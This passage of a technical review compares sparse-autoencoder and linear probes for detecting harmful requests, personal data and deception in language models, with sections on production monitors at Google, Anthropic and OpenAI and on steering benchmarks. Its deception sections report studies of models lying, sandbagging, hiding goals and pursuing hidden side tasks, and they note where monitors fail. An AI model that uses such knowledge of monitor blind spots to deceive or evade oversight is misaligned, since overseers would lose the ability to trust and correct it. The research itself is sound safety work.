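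Both kinds of probe can learn to recognise a dataset instead of an attack. This is especially easy when every prompt in a dataset has the same label, as in 11 of the 17 datasets. A classifier trained to name the source dataset was right 96.6% of the time with SAE latents and 89.1% with raw activations. Fomin counted a latent as a shortcut if its weight in the malicious-prompt classifier fell by at least half, or changed sign, when one of the datasets was left out of training. Of the 50 most heavily weighted latents, 28% were shortcuts on Llama and 44% on Gemma. Removing them barely changed the overall results, because other latents carried the same information.

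### What the SAE leaves out

To test whether their SAE had lost the relevant information, DeepMind's team trained ordinary probes on its reconstructions and compared them with probes on the original activations. On familiar text, the probes on reconstructions scored less than 0.003 lower. On the shifted text, they scored 0.048 lower with the original SAE and 0.039 lower with one fine-tuned on conversations.

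If these are differences in AUROC, like the study's main scores, a drop of 0.048 lowers the probe's score from 0.999 to about 0.951. Given a harmful and a harmless request, the probe would then rate the harmless one as more harmful about 1 time in 20, compared with 1 in 1,000 before. The SAE kept enough information to separate the familiar examples but lost some of the information a probe needs to classify new ones.

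The team had fine-tuned the SAE because its original training used web-style text formatted as user messages, without the model's replies. Fine-tuning on real conversations closed about half the gap between SAE probes and the ordinary probe. Neither training a new SAE from scratch on conversations nor adding the harmful-intent prompts to the fine-tuning data did any better. Fine-tuning reduced the loss from reconstruction by only about a fifth, so it probably helped mainly by giving the SAE more suitable latents rather than by preserving more information.

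Smith and colleagues offer several explanations for the remaining gap and suspect that more than one applies:

- Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts. Even a perfect SAE would then give a sparse probe little help.
- It may be a simple combination, but the SAE may have learned the component concepts badly.
- Some of the necessary directions may be missing from the dictionary, so the probe has to approximate them with others.
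- The dictionary may represent accidental patterns as well as it represents the relevant concepts, in which case a sparse probe has no reason to prefer the relevant ones.

The loss from reconstruction supports the explanation that directions are missing, but it can't rule out the other explanations. Before comparing the probes, the team had used latents to find and remove some accidental patterns from the data. This probably helped the ordinary probe as well, which makes the comparison somewhat unfair to SAEs.

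To add back what the SAE had missed, Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic subtracted its reconstruction from the activation, trained a classifier on the difference, and gave the classifier's predictions to the SAE probe as an extra input. This closed the gap where the SAE probe had been behind. Surprisingly, a classifier trained only on the difference did about as well as one trained on the latents or the full activations. They suggest that this is because shrinkage leaves a little of each concept in the difference, where a classifier can still detect it.

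### Google DeepMind's change of priorities

In the same post, Smith and colleagues announced that they would give less priority to fundamental SAE research. They found their own result disheartening but not enough to justify this decision. They also cited the 113-dataset study and other teams' negative results on steering models and removing knowledge from them. They argued that if SAEs were a major advance, it should not be so hard to find tasks where they beat simpler methods.

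They thought the field had probably invested too much in SAEs, but they still saw a role for them in investigating puzzling behaviour and faulty datasets. They recommended that future work on SAEs put less effort into reconstructing activations with fewer latents and more into finding and fixing particular faults, as Matryoshka SAEs do for absorption.

The Google DeepMind team later extended this reasoning to interpretability as a whole. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes its move away from fully reverse-engineering models towards problems where researchers can measure progress. The team recommends trying prompting, steering, probing and reading a model's written reasoning first, and designing something more complex only if those fail. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) supports the change with an example from Anthropic, where simple steering worked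 better than more complex methods for studying whether a Claude model recognised that it was being tested.

An ordinary probe detected harmful intent easily, and one easy task can't show how useful SAEs are on other tasks. The main argument for changing priorities is that several teams looked for an advantage from SAEs on many tasks and found little.

### Asking the model first

The method that did best overall in OpenAI's trial needed no SAE. It is called prompted probing, and for detecting violence it works as follows:

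1. Put the passage into a new message to the model.
2. Add a question after it: "Does the passage contain violence?"
3. Run the model up to the point where it would begin its answer.
4. Train an ordinary linear probe on the activation at that last token.

The question prompts the model to gather the evidence about violence at the token the probe will read. Tillman and Mossing suggest that this works much like max pooling, except that the model's own attention determines which evidence to gather. Putting the question before the passage as well as after it helped only slightly more.

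Prompted probes needed the fewest labelled examples. With plenty of examples, they did about as well as the pooled SAE probes. On new kinds of text, prompted probes matched or beat ordinary last-token probes in all four cases. Tillman and Mossing write in a short summary of the work that combining asking the model with probing it works better than doing either alone.

Asking the model directly and comparing its scores for "Yes" and "No" also worked well when labels were scarce, but it did badly on the factual questions. All the probing methods picked out GPT-4o's false statements much better than its own yes-or-no answers did.

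Combining methods helped little. An SAE probe used with the question was not much better than a pooled SAE probe alone, and a classifier that combined the prompted probe with the model's yes-or-no answer was no better than the stronger of the two. The comparison probably underestimates how well asking the model can work, because Tillman and Mossing spent little time on the question's wording and did not let the model reason before answering. They also mention that a much smaller model, fine-tuned for moderation on a different and larger dataset, matched or slightly beat their best methods on harassment and violence.

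Prompted probing needs extra computation for every question. Tillman and Mossing also warn that a model asked to check its own output might have an incentive to mislead the monitor. An ordinary probe can read the activations from the original run, without telling the model it is being checked.

### From instructed lies to spontaneous ones

The AI safety organisation Apollo Research tested ordinary probes on deception. In *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues gave a model the same factual statement twice, telling it once to pretend to be honest and once to pretend to be deceptive. A probe learned to tell which instruction the model had received. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) explains that they then tested the probe on situations where the model deceived without being told to, such as by concealing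 insider trading.

Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) report in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* that Apollo's probe was trained without the last five tokens of each statement. In "The blue whale is the largest mammal", this leaves out the words that make the statement true or false, so the probe has to rely on the effect of the instruction. They also report that the probe had AUROCs above 0.96 on tests that included insider trading and sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on an evaluation). Smith and colleagues report that Apollo also tried SAE probes, but the linear probes did better.

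The same method was much less reliable when Natarajan and colleagues applied it to Gemma 2 9B, with an average AUROC of 0.689 over ten deception datasets. The AUROC was 0.984 on a game in which the model was told to convince someone of a falsehood, but only 0.518 on sandbagging. On questions where the model was under pressure to contradict known facts, it was 0.374, which is worse than guessing.

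Linear probes trained on examples from the same dataset they were tested on scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets, so Gemma's activations contained the information needed to detect deception. But the direction learned from one kind of deception did not fit the others.

Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes with different settings to find out which settings mattered most. The wording of the honest and deceptive instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in AUROC, the layer 2.7% and the choice of tokens 0.6%. The small effect of token choice doesn't contradict the evidence on pooling, because every probe averaged over some part of the response and none used a maximum or learned weights.

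Choosing one better instruction for all the datasets raised the average to 0.721. Choosing the best instruction for each dataset raised it to 0.797, but that choice used the test scores, so 0.797 is an upper limit. Natarajan and colleagues recommend deciding which kind of deception matters and training a probe for it.

Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, found equally uneven transfer on Llama-3.1-8B. A probe trained on one of Apollo's datasets, in which the model plays deceptive roles, scored 0.874 and 0.706 on two others about insider trading and 0.606 on one about sandbagging.

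A follow-up experiment tried to improve transfer by restricting the probe to interpretable directions, which is also one of the hopes for SAE probes. It used the 100 directions along which the training activations varied most, instead of an SAE. A language model described each direction from example texts and rated how well it would generalise. A probe limited to the 19 top-rated directions improved from 0.706 to 0.881 on one insider-trading test, but only from 0.606 to 0.662 on sandbagging. Descriptions can therefore help remove misleading directions from a probe, even without sparse latents.

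Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, compared SAE latents and raw activations directly, on layer 31 of Gemma-2-27B. They trained logistic regressions on a mixture of fabrications, omissions and exaggerations, then tested them on four other kinds of lie:

| Kind of lie | Raw activations | SAE latents |
|---|---|---|
| Convincing someone of a false identity | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Denying knowledge of the user's gender | 0.51 | 0.46 |
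| Choosing wrong answers in a harmful context | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Denying hazardous knowledge | 0.35 | 0.31 |

The two inputs gave similar results, but mostly because both classifiers failed. Scores near 0.5 give little indication of which input is better. The scores of 0.35 and 0.31 mean that the classifiers tended to rate the honest answers as more deceptive than the lies, which is worse than simply failing to transfer.

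### More varied training data

In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) tried to solve the transfer problem with more varied data. They assembled 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources, labelled by whether the model's final reply contradicts something established in the transcript. Many end with a question such as "Did you answer accurately?" and an honest or dishonest "Yes" or "No".

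The team tested the probes on AI agents doing ordinary computer tasks. Some agents also had instructions to pursue a hidden side task. After each action, the team inserted a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and compared the probe's scores for the answers "Yes" and "No". This is close to prompted probing, except that the team supplied both answers.

The best probes had an AUROC of 0.987 on one collection of tasks and 0.980 on another. The best language-model monitors that read the agents' actions, but not their reasoning, scored 0.977 and 0.976. The probes kept improving as training data was added, up to the full dataset. The researchers warn that false alarms may still be a problem in practice. They also set the cut-offs for their detection rates on the test data, which a real user could not do.

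Reading more of the text mattered for one of the three largest models, Kimi K3. On that model, probes that combined several tokens and layers scored 0.98, while an ensemble of linear probes that each read one token scored 0.89. On the other two, all the designs scored within 0.05 of each other. The study did not include SAE probes, so it does not show whether SAE latents would gain as much from varied training data.

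The hardest tests involved lies that nobody could identify from the transcript alone. Hollinsworth and colleagues used eight versions of a Qwen model, each trained to pursue a hidden goal and deny having it. On five of the eight, the probes separated false denials from true ones with AUROCs between 0.904 and 0.997. But the probes' median AUROC was 0.908, slightly below the 0.913 obtained by simply measuring the model's preference for admitting or denying the lie.

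Such tests assume that the model believes it has the goal. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) question this assumption with evidence that some models trained for lie-detection research may not hold the beliefs they are supposed to be lying about. Hollinsworth and colleagues may have encountered this problem. Their probe scored only 0.63 on a model trained to do badly at mathematics on purpose, but 0.93 when the conversation included an example of the model doing so.

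## Deployed systems and what each method costs to run

Rakuten, a Japanese internet company, uses SAE probes to find personal information in the messages people send to its AI agents. Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* presents this as the first known use of SAEs in a company's language-model guardrails. Goodfire sells interpretability tools and built the detector with Rakuten. Google DeepMind and Anthropic have also published details of production classifiers that read activations, but these are probes on raw activations.

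### Personal information at Rakuten

The detector labels each token as part of a name, address, phone number or email address, or as none of these. It reads a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, which processes the same messages alongside the model that answers the user. Goodfire trained an SAE with 32,768 latents on layer 12 of this model, using English and Japanese text. To avoid training the probes on real people's details, the team used messages written by language models. The probes then had to work on real messages, which varied more in format and length.

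Goodfire compared the SAE probes with raw-activation probes, attention probes on both kinds of input, and DeBERTa, a small language model fine-tuned for the task. The main measure was recall, because anything the detector misses stays in the data. The SAE probes had higher recall than the other probes and performed considerably better on real messages. DeBERTa matched them when a detection had to cover exactly the right tokens, and beat them when covering half of them was enough.

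Most earlier tests had found that SAE probes do worse under distribution shift. Goodfire suggests several reasons why its result differed: a larger shift, labels for single tokens instead of whole texts, a smaller dictionary, and the Japanese text, which Llama 3.1 does not officially support. Some evidence supports the last reason, since on messages like the training data, SAE probes did better in Japanese and in mixed text, but not in English alone. However, the Japanese test used a different SAE and a different version of Llama.

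The type of classifier may also have mattered, because neither of the main probes was linear. Goodfire tried logistic regression and two methods built from decision trees, random forests and XGBoost. It kept the best for each type of input, which was a random forest for the latents and XGBoost for the raw activations. A decision tree splits the data on one value at a time, which suits latents because a single latent may correspond to a concept. In the raw activations, a concept's direction is usually spread across thousands of entries, so a tree needs many splits to approximate it, whereas logistic regression can use the whole direction at once. If Goodfire chose the classifiers by their results on synthetic messages, it may have passed over a linear probe that would have done better on real ones.

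The SAE probe had an F1 of 96% at finding personal information, compared with 51% for prompting Llama-3.1-8B to find it. Larger models could match the probe when prompted, but GPT-5 Mini cost about 10 times as much as the probe and Claude Opus 4.1 about 500 times as much. Goodfire notes that probes on raw activations offer the same savings as the SAE probe, because they read the same small model.

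DeBERTa is even smaller, and Goodfire accepts that fine-tuning is better in some settings. It argues for probes because, once the small model is running, a company can add new detectors with little training and almost no extra computation. Ordinary probes have the same advantage, but an SAE also provides latents that people can inspect for accidental patterns. Goodfire found the latents in its detector very interpretable but did not report those results.

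### Probes in Gemini

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes research that guided Google's use of probes in Gemini. The probes read one middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. These requests are hard to identify because legitimate security work involves very similar ones.

The researchers trained most of their probes only on short prompts, then tested them on other kinds, including prompts close to a million tokens long. Their overall measure is a weighted average of error rates, in which a false alarm on ordinary traffic counts ten times as much as a missed attack. The table gives some of the results, in per cent:

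| Classifier | Missed attacks, short prompts | Missed attacks, long prompts | False alarms, long ordinary prompts | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over tokens | 13.7 | 99.1 | 0.5 | 6.2 |
| Linear probe, maximum of a moving average | 11.4 | 1.7 | 13.6 | 8.6 |
| Attention-pooled probe | 10.0 | 87.9 | 0.0 | 3.5 |
| Rolling attention probe | 8.6 | 3.0 | 1.2 | 2.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to classify | 8.6 | 6.1 | 0.7 | 2.0 |

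The two linear probes differ only in pooling, and long prompts worsen the usual weaknesses of averages and maxima. The probe that averages misses nearly every attack in a long prompt, while the one that takes the maximum wrongly flags about one in seven long ordinary prompts.

The rolling attention probe is a compromise between the two. It first passes each activation through a small neural network, which gives a vector y for each token. It then takes a weighted average over every window of ten tokens and keeps the highest result:

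score = max over t of [ Σ aⱼ(v·yⱼ) / Σ aⱼ ]

The sums run over the ten tokens that end at position t, and the weights aⱼ are learned, as in the attention-pooled probe. The full version uses ten sets of v and a. Averaging within each window reduces the effect of brief accidental peaks, and the rest of a long prompt can't dilute the signal from a relevant passage. The team also used AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program to improve its score, to try about 2,500 probe designs. The two designs they selected also take maxima over tokens.

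Training an attention-pooled probe directly on long prompts lowered its weighted error from 3.5% to 2.4%, slightly better than the rolling probe. But the activations no longer fit in the processors' memory, and training cost 22 times as much.

Kramár and colleagues estimate that their probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as a language-model classifier. In their main table, one version of the probe has an error of 2.5%, against 2.0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 2.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These results fit their description of the performance as "comparable" better than their claim that this version outperformed all the language models. The best arrangement was a cascade, in which the probe classifies the clear cases and Flash classifies the uncertain ones. The cascade cost about a fiftieth as much as Flash alone and had a lower error, though the error bars overlap.

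Kramár and colleagues cite SAE probes as related work but did not include them in the comparison.

### Probes in Claude

Anthropic's system also uses a cascade. In *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a linear probe reads the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5 at every token as the model writes. The probe uses all the model's layers because using fewer made it less accurate. If the probe's score passes a threshold, a second classifier, fine-tuned from the smaller model Claude Haiku 4.5, reads the exchange. The final score is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's.

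The training labels apply to whole exchanges, but the probe has to judge an exchange before it ends. In a harmful exchange the opening may be harmless, and ordinary training would push the probe to call it harmful anyway. Cunningham and colleagues therefore average the probe's scores over the last 16 tokens, which gives a smoothed score z at each position, and weight the loss by

wₜ = exp(zₜ) / Σ exp(zₛ)

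where the sum runs over all positions. If the smoothed scores at three positions are −4, −4 and 2, the third gets 99.5% of the weight. The probe can then score the opening as harmless with almost no penalty. In a harmless exchange the same weighting punishes a single confident false alarm heavily, which is appropriate because one alarm is enough to stop a response.

Anthropic ran the system on real traffic in December 2025. The probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the second classifier, and the system flagged 0.05% of all exchanges for refusal, which is fewer than 1 in 100 of those the probe sent on. The probe raises too many false alarms to be used alone, but it works well as a filter.

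Cunningham and colleagues compare the 0.05% with 0.38% for the system Anthropic described in 2025. Their own table gives a smaller improvement:

| System | Computation, relative to the previous generation | Refusals on real traffic |
|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 100% | 0.073% |
| One large classifier reading everything | 150% | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a large one | 27.8% | 0.036% |
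| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5% | 0.050% |

Replacing the small classifier with a probe cut compute by a factor of eight, while refusals rose slightly. The system with the probe was also the hardest to defeat when hired testers spent about 1,700 hours trying. The probe and the fine-tuned classifier tended to make different mistakes, so combining their scores worked better than combining those of two fine-tuned classifiers.

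Cunningham and colleagues mention SAE classifiers only in their review of earlier work. In Anthropic's preliminary trial in 2024, SAE latents sometimes did slightly better than raw activations, and the company has not published a comparison under production conditions. Its choice of a probe therefore shows that a probe was accurate enough and used little enough compute, but is weak evidence of how an SAE would have done.

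OpenAI also uses activation probes as the first layer of its internal monitoring, ahead of a reviewer based on a language model (*How we detect frontier model misalignment*, 2026). *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company's new monitoring adds about a fifth to its computing costs, but that figure covers the whole system, and the probes probably account for a tiny part of it.

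Reading activations may become more important as models improve. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from trying to break networks down completely into interpretable parts and now focuses more on safety work that should produce results within 18 months. Google DeepMind's team described a similar shift a year earlier. One reason for the shift is that newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way, so monitors that read only the text may miss more.

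Anthropic already bases some production monitors on tools that translate activations into text, although Lindsey does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes one such tool, the natural language autoencoder, which is built from two copies of the model under study.

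### The cost per token

Probes are cheap because the model has already computed the activations. In Gemma-2-9B an activation has 3,584 entries, so a linear probe on one layer needs 3,584 multiplications per token. An SAE encoder needs that many for every latent. With 131,072 latents, this comes to

131,072 × 3,584 ≈ 470 million

The model itself needs roughly one multiplication per parameter for each token, or about 9 billion. The table compares the extra cost of each method with that figure:

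| Method | Multiplications per token | Share of the model's own computation |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 3,584 | 0.00004% |
| Attention-pooled probe | 7,168 | 0.00008% |
| SAE probe that computes only its 128 latents | 459,000 | 0.005% |
| Full encoder, 16,384 latents | 59 million | 0.7% |
| Full encoder, 131,072 latents | 470 million | 5% |
| Full encoder, 1,048,576 latents | 3.8 billion | 42% |

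A probe that reads 128 SAE latents can skip computing the others only if the activation function treats each latent separately. ReLU and JumpReLU allow this because a latent's value depends only on its own weighted sum and threshold. TopK needs the full encoder because it has to compute every latent to find the k largest. BatchTopK SAEs usually switch to a fixed threshold after training, so they can skip the unused latents too. Goodfire kept a TopK step that compares latents across a whole sequence, so its detector needs the full encoder.

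That adds little to Rakuten's computation. The encoder's 32,768 latents take about 134 million multiplications per token, less than 2% of the roughly 8 billion for a full pass through Llama-3.1-8B. The added computation matters more when the classifier reads a model that is running anyway, as at Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Adding a full SAE with 131,072 latents to a model the size of Gemma-2-9B would increase the computation per token by about 5%, while a probe would add almost none. The SAE encoder's weights would also take up about 0.9 gigabytes of memory at two bytes each.

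Linear probes take less compute even when many detectors share one SAE. A thousand linear probes need 3.6 million multiplications per token, 130 times fewer than the full encoder. A thousand SAE probes that each read 128 latents, with none shared between probes, would use nearly the whole dictionary.

Methods that involve another run of a language model take far more computation. Prompted probing, for example, requires the model to process the passage a second time. For a model the size of Gemma-2-9B, that is another 9 billion multiplications per token, about 19 times as many as the encoder with 131,072 latents uses. Counting additions as well as multiplications, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that an all-layer probe on a model with 27 billion parameters takes about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters takes about 8 billion.

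### Training a dictionary or labelling examples

The two methods differ even more in how much training data they need. OpenAI trained the SAE in its detection trial on 136 billion tokens of pre-training text. A probe trained on 1,024 texts of 500 tokens each needs activations for about 512,000 tokens, roughly 270,000 times fewer. Someone who uses a public SAE skips this training, but each SAE fits one layer of one model, and Goodfire had to train its own.

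Labelling the training data is usually the main expense for a probe. Cybersecurity experts selected and labelled many of the prompts for the Gemini probes. Anthropic kept this cost down by generating synthetic training exchanges and scoring them with an existing classifier. Using more than about a quarter of that data did not improve the probe. When a company replaces its model, it can quickly refit the probe by running the same labelled texts through the new model, whereas an SAE usually needs another long training run.

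An SAE probe needs labels too. The 113-dataset study found no meaningful gain from SAE probes even with very small training sets, so the dictionary doesn't appear to reduce labelling work. Someone could skip the labels and choose a latent by its description, but it might miss relevant text, as the "living room" latent missed the French phrase.

Using a model's own neurons requires neither a dictionary nor labels. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) chose neurons in open models by looking at what activates them and what they contribute to the output. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword and similarity searches, but usually less accurately than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

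## Steering experiments: do the directions change what the model does?

Detectors read a model's activations without changing them. In a steering experiment, researchers change the activations while the model is writing and check whether the text changes as the direction's label predicts. Adding a direction labelled "yoga", for example, should make the model write about yoga. The simplest edit is

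h′ = h + αv

where v is the direction and α is the strength. The direction can be a probe's weights, the difference between the average activations of two classes, or the decoder direction of an SAE latent.

With an SAE, researchers can also fix a latent at a chosen value, which they call clamping. They replace the latent's value zᵢ with α, decode the new code, and add back whatever the SAE had failed to reconstruct. Everything else cancels, which leaves

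h′ = h + (α − zᵢ)dᵢ

Clamping therefore also moves the activation along a single direction, but by less when the latent is already active.

Steering tests whether the rest of the network responds to a direction, which accuracy doesn't measure. Amnesic probing tests this too, but by deleting a direction instead of adding one. Successful steering doesn't prove that the model normally uses the direction this way, because strong steering can produce activations that ordinary text never would.

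### Why a good detector can steer badly

A probe's weights can point in a different direction from the concept because they also cancel noise, as the weights (1, −1) do in the earlier two-entry example. The noise averages out across many examples, so the difference between the class averages in that case points along (1, 0), the direction in which the concept changes the activation. Steering along the probe's weights changes the second entry as much as the first, and disturbs whatever later layers use the second entry for.

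Probe weights also depend more on the training sample than the difference between class averages does. Mehrafarin and Konstas trained each probe five times on different subsets of questions and compared the two least similar versions. Their median cosine similarity was 0.82 for LLaMA and 0.84 for Qwen, compared with 0.99 for the difference between class averages.

Even a stable direction may have little effect on the output. Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, measure a concept by the total probability P of the tokens that express it. For a small step along v,

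change in P ≈ σ(Jv) · σ(r) · corr(r, Jv)

Here Jv is the change in the scores that the model's final softmax turns into token probabilities, and r is 1 for tokens that express the concept and 0 for all others. The standard deviations σ and the correlation weight each token by its current probability.

The first factor, capacity, is how much the step changes the output at all. In four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, about 23 to 47 directions, roughly 1% of the residual stream's dimensions, accounted for most of this sensitivity. Differences between class averages had 26% more capacity than probe weights.

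The second factor, responsiveness, equals √(P(1 − P)). It is 0.5 when P is 0.5 but 0.01 when P is 0.0001, so a concept is hard to introduce when the context makes it very unlikely. The third factor, alignment, measures whether the step favours the concept's tokens over others. It varies with context, and when it was low, the same direction could make its concept less likely.

### Ten simple topics in 2024

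In an early benchmark, *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control*, Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) tried to make four models mention one of ten topics, such as coffee, chess or San Francisco, in response to 210 open-ended prompts. They counted an attempt as successful if the topic word appeared in the output. Their probes detected every topic with 100% test accuracy but steered poorly. SAE latents also steered poorly.

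Two methods based on the output vocabulary did better. The logit lens multiplies a middle layer's activation by the model's output weights to see which tokens the activation favours, and the tuned lens applies a learned linear transformation first. Bhalla and colleagues reversed these calculations to find an edit that would raise a chosen token's score. When the text stayed about as coherent as the unedited model's, the lens edits succeeded roughly 50% to 60% of the time. Asking for the topic in the prompt worked better than any of the edits.

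The test favoured the lenses because they push the model directly towards the word that counts as a success. On broader goals, such as using religious language or answering in French, no method that edited activations worked reliably across models, and the researchers could not apply the logit lens to the French task.

They also found that SAE directions were fairly similar to probe directions but almost at right angles to the lens directions. They suggested that probes and SAEs may mostly represent text the model has already read, whereas the lenses represent what it is about to write. Later work on individual latents supports this explanation.

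### AxBench

The best-known comparison is *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025). It covers 500 concepts at each of four layers, two in the chat version of Gemma-2-2B and two in the chat version of Gemma-2-9B. The concepts come from Neuronpedia, a website with automatically written descriptions of SAE latents. The supervised methods had 144 training examples for each concept, half of them positive.

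The detection test includes deliberately confusing negatives, which use a related word in a different sense. In the steering test, the model answers ten ordinary instructions at each of 14 steering strengths. Five instructions are used to choose the strength and the other five to score it. A language model rates each answer 0, 1 or 2 separately for including the concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of these three ratings, so ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and a zero on any of the three gives 0.

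These are the averages over the four places:

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoReFT, fine-tuned edits to activations | – | 0.741 |
| LoRA, fine-tuning a small set of added weights | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, one direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference between class averages | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE latent chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
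| SAE latent chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Full fine-tuning scored 0.676 for steering, but only on the smaller model and 20 concepts.

The paper's subtitle, "Even Simple Baselines Outperform Sparse Autoencoders", is true of the difference between class averages but not of the linear probe, which steered worse than the SAE. Compared concept by concept, the probe beat the SAE 43% of the time, counting each tie as half a win.

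Wu and colleagues chose the SAE latents in two ways. In the main version, they took each concept from the description of a latent, then used that latent both to detect the concept and to make the model produce it. If the description is wrong, the SAE fails both tests, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that poor descriptions partly explain its weak results. In the second version, they ran labelled examples of each concept through the SAE and picked the latent with the highest AUROC. This raised the detection score from 0.695 to 0.917, but steering got slightly worse.

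GPT-4o-mini wrote the positive training examples and the Gemma model being steered wrote the negative ones, so any direction learned from them may partly represent the difference between the two models' writing. A classifier that only counted words reached an AUROC of 0.914, which suggests that the examples contained many superficial clues. This flaw can't explain why the probe steered worse than the difference between averages, since both used the same examples.

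ReFT-r1 shows that one direction can be good at both detecting a concept and steering the model. Training optimizes the direction both to detect the concept and to make the model more likely to write the positive examples. But ReFT-r1 needs labelled data and steers less well than a prompt.

### Choosing latents by what they promote

*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) argues that AxBench steered with the wrong latents. The paper distinguishes latents that mostly respond to the input from those that mostly affect the output. One latent at layer 8 of Gemma-2 responds strongly to the word "primary". Steering strongly with it produces "school school school", as if the model were continuing from "primary". A latent at layer 22 promotes the word "hair", and steering with it can give a fluent sentence about a girl whose hair is a mess.

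Their output score can identify the second kind with a single run of the model:

1. Apply the logit lens to the latent's decoder direction to list the 20 tokens it should promote.
2. Give the model a neutral opening, "In my experience,", and strongly amplify the latent.
3. Measure how likely the highest-ranked of those 20 tokens becomes, compared with the model's output before the change.

High output scores are common only in later layers, and few latents respond clearly to an input and also have a high output score. The next table gives steering scores for the chat version of Gemma-2-9B:

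| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, as published in AxBench | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, rerun by Arad and colleagues | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, only latents with an output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| Difference between class averages, AxBench | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| ReFT-r1, AxBench | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Prompting, AxBench | 1.075 | 1.072 |

The two- to threefold improvement that Arad and colleagues report compares their filtered result with AxBench's published one. Compared with their own rerun, the filter raised the score by 86% at layer 20 and 21% at layer 31. The rest of the gain came from other changes, including different instructions and a different judge. They did not rerun the competing methods under the new conditions, so we can't tell from the table which method is best. Their filtered score also leaves out every concept whose latent fails the test, while the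 competitors' scores cover all the concepts.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Input to Output*, tried the same filter on Gemma-2-2B with AxBench's procedure and found no such gain. They point out that the model size, judge, instructions and rule for choosing the strength all differed. The rule matters a lot, since on one set of generated texts AxBench's rule gave an average score of 0.140 and the rule used by Arad and colleagues gave 0.105. However, *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) chose latents by their effect on the model's confidence in its next token, and steering scores rose on all three models, with the largest relative gain on Gemma-2-2B. Choosing latents by their effect seems to help, but the benefit depends on how researchers measure that effect.

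Liu and colleagues also had an AI agent describe what activates a latent and what it promotes. Of 215 latents with reliable descriptions of both, 70.7% promoted something different from what activated them. One responds to tourism and promotes place names such as Malibu and Puglia. Another responds to "progress" and promotes British forms such as "whilst". An automated interpretation based only on activating texts would predict the wrong steering effect for both latents.

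### Latents relabelled from forum tags

In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) replaced the automatic descriptions with labels written by people. They used posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their questions with topics such as "baseball". For each latent, they measured the share of each post's tokens that activated it and looked for the tag that this share predicted best. They dropped rare tags and any latents with very low output scores, then kept the 50 best latent-tag pairs from each forum.

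On several forums, steering Gemma-2-9B with these latents came close to AxBench's published score for LoRA, about 0.6. When a user asked for names for a YouTube channel about applying to graduate school, the model steered with the "dinosaur" latent suggested "Dino Academy" and "Fossil Hunters". Prompting still scored higher overall, and it also improved with the simpler labels. The latents scored nearly as well as prompting on including the concept, so most of the remaining gap came from damage to fluency or instruction-following. Jørgensen and Hansen describe steering as "controlled damage".

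Jørgensen and Hansen's title says SAEs "can" outperform simple baselines, but their experiment doesn't compare the methods on equal terms. AxBench required every method to produce 500 given concepts, while they kept only the best-matching pairs from a very large number. The LoRA score comes from AxBench's concepts, and nobody computed a difference-in-means direction from the same forum posts. The method also failed to steer Llama-3.1-8B well.

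Better names explain only part of the improvement. When Jørgensen and Hansen used the original Neuronpedia descriptions, the selected latents still steered better than random ones, even without the output-score filter. Matching latents to tags had also picked out latents that were easier to steer with.

### What labels leave for the SAE to do

SAEs are attractive for steering mainly because they supply directions without labelled examples. If choosing the latent requires labels, the same examples could give a direction directly, by subtracting one group's average activation from the other's. The SAE could still help in a more limited way, because its directions are learned without the labels. An accidental pattern in the examples may lead to the wrong latent, but it can't distort that latent's direction.

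In *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, Liu, Wang and Zou (2026) compared these options using the same labelled data. They steered with whole sets of latents, each weighted by its average activity, and tried four rules for choosing the set. The table gives success rates in per cent. In the knowledge-conflict task, the prompt contradicts what the model learned in training.

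| Model and task | No steering | Difference between averages | Probe | SAE latents, range over four rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, knowledge conflicts | 38.1 | 63.6 | 65.4 | 68.5–70.0 |
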